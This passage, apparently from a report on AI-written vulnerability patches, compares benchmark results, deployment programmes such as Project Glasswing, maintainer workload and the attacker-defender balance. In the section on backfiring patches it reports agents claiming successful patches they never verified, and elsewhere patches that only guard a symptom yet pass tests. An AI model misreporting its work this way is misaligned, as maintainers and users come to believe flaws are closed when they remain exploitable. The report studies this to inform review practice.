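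| | Claude Code, 2025 | Weakest agent, 2026 | Best agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched correctly | 33 of 63 | about 36 | about 45 |
| Correct share of patches that passed the checks | 62% | about 60% | about 80% |

The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the 2025 result combines three runs and each 2026 agent had only one. But a project that accepted every patch from the best agent that passed these checks would still have accepted one wrong patch for every four correct ones. The newest model in the test dates from February 2026, and later models probably do better.

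The 145 wrong patches that passed the checks involved only 34 of the 63 flaws. For the other 29, every patch that passed was correct. Applying patches without human review would be much safer if these two groups of flaws could be identified in advance, but Team Atlanta has not yet published the results for each flaw.

Team Atlanta sorted the errors by type, with some patches counted under more than one:

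| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke other behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on the wrong function or type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong way to close the flaw | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

In a flaw based on Log4j2, a Java logging library, many agents tried to restrict a dangerous lookup feature to a list of approved protocols, but the correct fix was to turn the feature off. In Wireshark, many agents kept using an attacker-controlled length from the incoming packet to size a memory operation.

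Having several agents patch the same flaw helped somewhat. GPT-5.3 Codex, one of the models under test, chose among the patches that had passed the checks, with no other evidence of which was correct. On average, choosing among three candidates gave the best results, and adding more did not reliably help. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent in the group. This method is cheap compared with expert review, but it can't help when all the candidates are wrong.

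### What the deployment programmes report

Programmes that work with maintainers publish counts of flaws found and fixed, but the available figures don't include the share of AI-written patches that maintainers accepted unchanged.

Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to a Google statement repeated in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Some of those projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. The figure excludes any patches that Google's reviewers discarded and isn't broken down by weakness class.

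An undated snapshot of Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, the public dashboard for its Patch the Planet project with OpenAI, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 code bases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 were reported or confirmed but had no fix under way. The total includes reports closed during triage, so 466 out of 2,036 is not an acceptance rate. Nor is 466 out of the 679 merged and open fixes, because rejected fixes may be missing from both groups. The dashboard gives most issues a severity rating but no weakness class.

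Microsoft and GitHub ran a smaller pilot with more human checking, using MDASH, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Several members of the MDASH team came from Team Atlanta, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer.

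A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial in which a Microsoft model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The 55 fixes are evidence that checked reports are useful, but not that AI-written patches are safe to apply, because people worked out the suggested fixes.

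Several competition teams have also continued their work. Woeste gives the number of fixes for FuzzingBrain and for Team Atlanta, which uses a shared platform called OSS-CRS. A third team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other software, but Woeste doesn't say how many were fixed.

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
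| CodeMender, April to October 2025 | – | 72 contributed | Google engineers, then maintainers |
| Patch the Planet, undated | 2,036 potential | 466 merged, 213 open | Trail of Bits engineers, then maintainers |
| MDASH pilot, to 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55, of which 14 released | Microsoft researchers, then maintainers |
| FuzzingBrain, since the competition | 62 | 36 | Maintainers, who confirmed 43 flaws |
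| Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS | 25 | 9 | Maintainers, who are fixing 8 more |

DARPA also paid the finalists to look for flaws in important software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, by the time the payments ended in March. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million available.

Google's 2024 pipeline provides the closest figure to a true acceptance rate. The results given earlier for its two rounds of review imply that 76 to 86% of the generated changes passed both. But the pipeline ran on Google's own code, where the reviewers were paid staff.

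### What an ordinary test pipeline would admit

Many projects automatically build each proposed change and run their existing tests. If a project merged every patch that passed, the share of unsafe patches could vary widely with the type of flaw. Al-Maamari's Java study allows a direct calculation:

| | Permission flaws | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Patches written | 20 | 319 |
| Compiled and passed the test suite | 10 | 112 |
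| Of these, closed the flaw | 3 | 79 |
| Of these, left the flaw open | 7 (70%) | 33 (29%) |

Seven of the ten permission patches that an ordinary pipeline would have accepted were still exploitable. The tests could catch a patch that broke something, but they didn't include requests from users who should be denied access.

The 70% is a very rough estimate. Even ten independent patches would be consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. These patches weren't independent, because the model wrote five for each of only four flaws, so all seven unsafe patches could concern just two flaws. The model also worked from a single prompt, and newer agents do much better on access control. The figure is more useful as a warning about the tests than as a forecast for current models.

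The study's security check would, by definition, have stopped all 33 unsafe patches. A maintainer can add such a check only if someone has written an attack for it to run. For a permission flaw, that may mean setting up two user accounts, deciding what each may do, and writing a test that tries to break those rules. Whoever does this has already done much of the work of a review.

### The time reviewers have

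The strongest practical argument for automatic patching is that few projects have enough people to review everything. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), estimates that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and less popular ones about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once.

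An ImageMagick maintainer in the MDASH pilot told the organisers that it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. In *Death by a thousand slops*, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl writes that colleagues on the project may have only three hours a week for it. At ImageMagick's pace, a volunteer with three hours a week could understand three to six reports in that time, and would need 33 to 67 weeks to understand a batch of 200.

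curl has since ended its programme of rewards for bug reports. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) attributes this to a surge of AI-generated reports that each took hours to check. The terminal program Ghostty is moving to a model in which only invited people can contribute code. Both measures reduce the load, but they may also turn away good fixes.

Sending maintainers patches instead of bare reports doesn't necessarily save them time. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a maintainer of several open-source projects describes letting the coding agent Jules work on two of them during a holiday. Jules opened new proposals every day because nobody had merged the earlier ones. The maintainer came home to more than 120 proposals containing about five different changes. The changes addressed real problems, but none was quite right. In this case, removing duplicates would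 have saved far more time than using a better model.

Reviewing also takes money that many projects lack. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024. In an article for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarised by Zorz, six authors argue that a person must still assess the extra volume of AI-written code even if its quality improves. Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025.

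Waiting for human review leaves a flaw open for longer. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, according to Shen and colleagues. The systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes. But dropping human review would remove only part of that difference, because users stay exposed until a fix is released. In the MDASH pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes had not reached an official release by mid-November, although maintainers had already made them. Zorz also notes that when an application is built from many open-source components, each needs its own patch and release, in sequence.

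### Reviewing every patch

OpenSSF's guidance comes close to requiring human review of every patch. Wheeler tells developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix all vulnerabilities, and compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write a lot of straightforward code but struggle with local context. According to the guidance, AI can be especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has told it what needs fixing, and is weakest on complex flaws.

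Wheeler sets no threshold below which a patch can skip review. Patch size would be a poor basis for one, since both the correct mruby fix and the agent's wrong one were short.

Human review doesn't guarantee a correct patch. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted 98 patches by a small model, and about 22 of them failed to block an attack that the agents hadn't seen. But review is the only check in common use that can catch a wrong rule, such as a permission patch that gives the wrong group of people access. It works best when the reviewer has time to trace the flaw, which a maintainer with hundreds of reports lacks.

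### Choosing by weakness class and by evidence

A project could instead review only the patches most likely to be wrong. Al-Maamari proposes concentrating human effort on access control and input validation, the classes with the lowest repair rates in the Java study.

The competition results suggest that vulnerability class alone is an unreliable guide to which patches can skip review. Infinite loops had the highest repair rate in Al-Maamari's study, at 45%, so a project following that ranking would review them least. In DARPA's final, however, every competition system and both comparison agents failed on seven Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. The results probably differ because Al-Maamari supplied the vulnerable code, while the competition systems had to work from a timeout, which gives little information about where the fault is. A project can reasonably add a review because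 of a flaw's class, but the samples are too small to justify skipping one on that basis.

The quality of the evidence for a particular patch is a better basis for deciding whether to apply it without review. Three of the competition systems, from Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, already worked this way. They could write a patch for a suspected flaw without a PoC, but they held such patches to stricter rules. Theori's RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its PoC-based patches had done. FuzzingBrain's system waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. All three also limited the number of such patches per challenge.

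Patches written without a PoC were sometimes correct. In the network program shadowsocks, the same overflow occurred in five places within one large function, and three systems fixed places for which they had no PoC. But without a PoC, a live project can't rerun the attack to test the patch, so it has little reason to apply the patch unreviewed.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems tested each patch against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. They did not test these measures separately, but FuzzingBrain's system did much of this checking and still had the lowest patch accuracy, 23.3%, of the five systems whose patch accuracy they discuss. Shellphish's system, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, produced no wrong patches, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to strict filtering and an easier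 mix of flaws.

More evidence makes a patch safer to apply, but on PatchBench more than a quarter of the best agent's patches were wrong even though they stopped the PoC and held up on related inputs. PatchBench's further checks need a reference patch, which doesn't exist for a new flaw. None of these results supports permanently applying unreviewed patches across all vulnerability classes.

When a patch fails a check, Al-Maamari advises against asking the model to refine it, because only one of the 319 patches fell just short of full marks. This advice depends on how the study scored patches, since a patch that failed the PoC test received zero for security and could not score above about 0.5, however close it was to a working fix. In Wei and colleagues' test, retries with feedback more than doubled the repair rate. It therefore makes sense to let the agent retry before a person spends time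 on the patch, as long as someone later tests the result with an attack the agent hasn't seen.

### Temporary mitigations

A patch that is unsuitable as a permanent fix may still be useful for a few days. Al-Maamari cites a 2025 survey by Hu and colleagues for the view that patches which merely pass the tests can serve as temporary mitigations. Maintainers would apply such a patch automatically and replace it once someone had reviewed a proper fix.

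A patch used as a stopgap has to meet a lower standard, because some loss of function may be acceptable for a short time. On PatchBench, the best agent passed the security check on 81.7% of the tasks but solved only 59.2%. Some of the patches that passed the check without solving the task would have been useful as stopgaps, as would some of those in 1Password's study that closed the flaw but broke other behaviour.

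Some wrong patches are acceptable for a while. In the picture viewer, refusing every file with a caption over 31 characters blocks some valid pictures, but it fixes the whole flaw, and users will notice and complain. Skipping long captions only in the thumbnail function is worse, even for a day, because printing a long caption still causes an overflow while everyone believes the problem is solved.

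A stopgap patch can therefore disable a vulnerable feature instead of preserving it. Agents that tried to keep part of the Log4j2 lookup feature working got the repair wrong, while turning the feature off was simpler and correct. But a patch that fixes a permission flaw in a hospital's records by denying everyone access to them, for example, could do more harm than the flaw.

There is also a risk that nobody replaces the stopgap. The median incomplete human fix already takes half a year to correct. If an automatic patch closes the bug report, the maintainers lose their reminder that the root cause is still there. Keeping the report open takes no extra work and makes it much less likely that the stopgap becomes permanent. Even a stopgap needs a behaviour check before it goes live, because it can be incomplete or introduce new bugs. The agent-written patch for freenginx left one route open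 and added a new crash.

### Staged release and rollback

An organisation that runs its own servers can limit the damage from a bad patch by using a staged release. It installs the patched version on a few machines, watches for errors, and installs it on the rest if none appear. If there are errors, it restores the previous version on those first machines, which is called a rollback.

An early rollout stage is more likely to expose a regression that occurs often. If a patch breaks a fraction *p* of requests and the first machines handle *n* independent requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a regression that affects one request in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about 30,000 requests. A busy website may handle that many in minutes. But if the patch breaks a feature that people use only at the end of the month, the failure could go unnoticed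 until then, whatever the total traffic.

This calculation also assumes that someone recognises the failure. A crash or an error message is easy to count, but monitoring software may record a picture with slightly wrong colours as a success. A staged release could catch at least some of the 55 errors in Team Atlanta's follow-up that changed other behaviour. It would rarely catch the 38 symptom guards or the 28 weak guards, because legitimate users don't send attacks, and a program can run normally for years with the flaw still open.

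Rolling back a security patch restores the original flaw. If the patch is public, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, so running the old version may be more dangerous than it was before the release. It is sometimes safer to keep the faulty patch and switch off the affected feature. Rollback may also be impossible if the new version has converted stored data into a format the old version can't read.

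Open-source maintainers have less control over a release than service operators do. They can publish a test version first, but they usually can't choose which users install it or see what happens on those users' machines. Once other projects have included the release, each of them has to act to withdraw it. An operator can therefore take more risk with an automatic patch on its own servers than a maintainer can with a library that thousands of programs use.

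## What uneven patching means for attackers and defenders

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures the relative ease of attacking and defending as a ratio. It divides what the defender has spent by the minimum an attacker must spend to expect a given level of success. If a company has spent $3 million on security and an attacker can expect to break in for $1 million, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. AI-written patches can lower the ratio only if they are correct and reach the machines that attackers target.

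### Five steps from a flaw to a protected user

| Step | How AI can speed it up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Models search large code bases quickly | Many findings are false alarms or duplicates |
| Correct patch | Agents often write a patch within an hour | Some weakness classes are harder to repair, and a symptom guard can pass for a fix |
| Acceptance | Models can sort reports and test patches | Someone still has to judge the patch |
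| Release | Models can look for fixes that a release lacks | The fix may exist only in the development version |
| Installation | Models could help test updates | Users may wait for months |

Losses compound across the steps. If each of the five steps succeeded for 80% of the flaws that reached it, users would be protected from only 33% of all the flaws. Speeding up one step may just lengthen the queue for the next.

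Projects often have a security fix on their main development branch that is missing from a released version, a problem discussed in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. That helps maintainers, but attackers can presumably run the same search.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in Project Glasswing

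The most detailed public record of the gap between finding flaws and fixing them comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations used the model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source findings on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's May figures, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for September.

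| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | 421 | – |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

These counts don't show who wrote the patches or whether they were correct.

Anthropic said in its first *Project Glasswing* update (2026) that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. It gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some fixes had probably gone unnoticed, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

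In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote on 8 June that almost none of the findings had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, but most remain secret.

The 90-day window could reasonably explain the backlog in June, but it no longer does. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports after more than five months. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without an outside check, so some of the unpatched ones were probably false alarms. The company may also have missed fixes that maintainers made quietly.

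Critics have sometimes made the gap look larger than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's separate list of individual findings with all 37,966 suspected flaws. But most of those suspected flaws had not been reported to maintainers, who couldn't have been expected to fix them. The 217 is probably too low as well, since VulnCheck has traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that Anthropic's figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

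Many findings wait in a queue before they reach a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers after this check. It had sent them another 3,225 without it. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

This moves work from Anthropic to the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by 6 November, finding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Severity ratings are another source of wasted effort. According to Garrity, among the findings that had ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, but maintainers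 rated only 51.3% that highly.

Organisations that fix their own code seem to move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial tool from Anthropic, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because these companies don't depend on volunteers or have to coordinate with an outside project. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and they don't show how many of the patches were correct.

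### Agents that both find and fix flaws

Most patching benchmarks give the agent a flaw that someone else has found. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without that help on 920 past memory flaws from 139 C and C++ projects. In one setting, the agent received a crash log and a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggered the flaw, and only had to write the patch. In the other, it received only the code and a way to build it, and had to find a flaw, write an input that crashed the program, and patch the flaw. A patch passed if it stopped the crash and the project's relevant tests still succeeded.

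| Agent | Patched a flaw it was given | Found a flaw | Found and patched a flaw | Also stopped the benchmark's known crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

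Agents that found a flaw nearly always produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests, and GPT-5.4 did so 97% of the time. Shi, Rheem and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is the main bottleneck, which is the opposite of Anthropic's experience with Glasswing. The two results are compatible because the benchmark ends when the tests pass. It doesn't include maintainers, releases or users, and it covers only memory flaws.

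The pass rates also somewhat overstate how reliable the patches are. A small fraction of the passing patches only added a guard where the program crashed, so the researchers recommend treating agents' patches as candidates for review.

The last column of the table matters most to defenders. Programs often contain several flaws, and the agent may find and patch a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind. With GPT-5.4, this left the known crash in place in about two-thirds of the successful runs. Each of those runs removed a real flaw, but an attacker who knew about the other one could still have exploited it. The researchers suggest asking agents to find and patch as many flaws as they can, but they didn't test this.

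Discovery has improved quickly. GPT-5.2-Codex found and patched a flaw in 20.7% of cases on an earlier set of 615 tasks, compared with 65.9% for GPT-5.4 on the full set. The two sets differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Attackers can use the same improvement, and they only need to find flaws, not patch them.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws and users install fixes

Estimates of the time from publication to exploitation range from days to most of a year, mainly because they measure different things. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.4% of the flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier.

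*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median age of 272 days for 1,656 flaws on a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Nearly half were more than a year old. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security firm Rapid7. On CISA's list, only about 23% of flaws were exploited within a week of disclosure.

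Part of the difference may come from the age of the flaws. A study of recently published flaws misses those that attackers will first exploit later, so it makes exploitation look faster than it is. If attackers have sped up over the years, a list that goes back many years makes exploitation look slower than it is now.

Rapid7 (2026) reports that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed severe flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. Garrity finds no such rise in early attacks. About 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. Neither count shows how many attacks involved AI.

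Users are slow to patch by all of these measures except the longest. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws known to be exploited and 107 days to fix others. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so the times may have changed.

If AI cut the time to write a patch from weeks to minutes, an organisation that took 87 days to install it would still be exposed for those 87 days. Installing patches faster would help that organisation more than writing them faster, although it can't help with flaws that attackers use before a fix exists.

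Few published flaws are used in attacks, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, conclude that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, Garrity could confirm that 14 (1.3%) had been exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general. A defender who patches the likely targets first can therefore remove much of the danger without clearing the whole backlog. However, attackers have had little time to exploit flaws found in the past few months, so the 1.3% could still rise.

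### How patching can backfire

If AI repairs some weakness classes better than others, the classes it repairs poorly will make up a growing share of the remaining flaws. Suppose a program has 100 memory flaws and 100 permission flaws, and AI correctly fixes 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Permission flaws would go from half of the total to 70 out of 80. The program would be safer, but a security team that relied on fuzzing and sanitizers would be poorly equipped to find the remaining flaws.

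This argument rests on unequal repair rates, which the exploitation figures above don't test. Glasswing's published flaws fit the argument but only weakly support it. Of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November, 65 are for out-of-bounds access or use-after-free, and only five are for bypassed authentication or broken authorization. Anthropic scanned many C programs, where memory flaws are common, so the list doesn't show that permission flaws were missed.

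A wrong patch can also be worse than no patch. Once it is public, maintainers close the report and users believe they are safe, while attackers can see from the change where the faulty code is. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves maintainers less time to prepare a release. If he is right, an incomplete fix that once might have gone unnoticed for half a year could now attract an attack much sooner.

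Good data support part of this concern by showing that many AI patches pass their tests but are still wrong. Agents can add to the false confidence. Shi, Rheem and colleagues found runs in which the agent claimed a successful patch that it had never verified. None of the exploitation studies above measures how often attackers exploit the vulnerabilities that bad patches leave open.

Hurried patching can cause outages too. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is one official's account of one incident, and it doesn't establish that AI wrote the patches.

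The risk of a regression rises with the number of fixes in a release. If 5% of security fixes cause a regression, as Li and Paxson estimate for human-written fixes, a release with 20 independent fixes has a 64% chance of at least one regression. With 100 fixes, the chance is over 99%. Most regressions are far less serious than an outage, but releases are getting larger. Anthropic notes that one from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

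Slowing down is also risky, because the original flaws stay open. Górny (2026), who packages software for Gentoo, a version of Linux, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that people are doing everything they can to patch the flood of reported flaws but may be making things worse.

### Which side gains

The main argument that defenders have the advantage is that they can find and fix flaws in their own code before release, when no attacker has seen it. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that this can work on a large scale. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the same code, and smaller still for software that nobody maintains. Garrity, who is sceptical of many claims about AI and security, also expects access to stronger models to help defenders more than attackers.

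Uneven patching could favour attackers, because a single unrepaired flaw may be all they need. If a program has 100 flaws and each has a 98% chance of a correct fix, there is an 87% chance that at least one remains. But that flaw may be useless to the attacker, or a second line of defence may stop the attack. If three independent protections each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. AI might let an attacker make ten times as many attempts, but a fourth protection of the same quality would cancel that out. In practice, protections are rarely independent, since one stolen password may defeat several.

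*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI might change each. The arguments include that attackers need only one success and, on the defenders' side, that attackers must penetrate all defences. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that no single answer covers the whole field and describes the individual assessments as preliminary and uncertain. They are based on a literature review and reasoning, not on measured attacks.

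Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that whether attackers or defenders benefit depends on how much both sides invest. They compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border, which the attacker can go around until it is complete. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks using undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

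A simplified calculation, cruder than their model, gives the same pattern and shows why repair matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender correctly fixes a share *r* of what it finds, and users install those fixes in time. The attacker can then expect to have 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*) usable flaws:

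| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 60% | Defender fixes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 | 66 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 70 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better discovery by both sides eventually leaves the attacker with nothing to use. If it fixes 60% of them, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds about 83% of the program's flaws, then falls only slightly. If it fixes half or less, every improvement in discovery helps the attacker. The same could apply to each weakness class separately, so better AI could favour defenders on memory flaws and attackers on permission flaws in the same program.

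The table assumes both sides improve at the same rate, but they may not. Defenders sometimes get stronger models first, as Glasswing's partners did, but it is uncertain how long that lead lasts. According to the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the Moody's report that Poireault describes, openly available models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten. After more than five months, Glasswing's maintainers had patched at most 39% of the flaws reported by May. If those figures are typical, the lead is too short for open-source projects to fix most of the flaws that the best models find.

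Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer in the long run, but warns of an interim period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Its own figures already show slow patching, but the long-run improvement is a forecast by a company that sells AI models.

The balance between attackers and defenders also varies from one defender to another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind in security. A shortage of skilled labour has limited attackers, and AI could remove that limit and allow far more attacks. Moody's analysts similarly expect smaller companies to become worthwhile targets as attacks get cheaper, although they know of no publicly documented criminal campaign in which AI agents have attacked on the scale seen in developers' own tests. A browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates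 could therefore gain from AI while a small hospital running old software loses. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the balance is meaningful only for specific operations, goals and adversaries.
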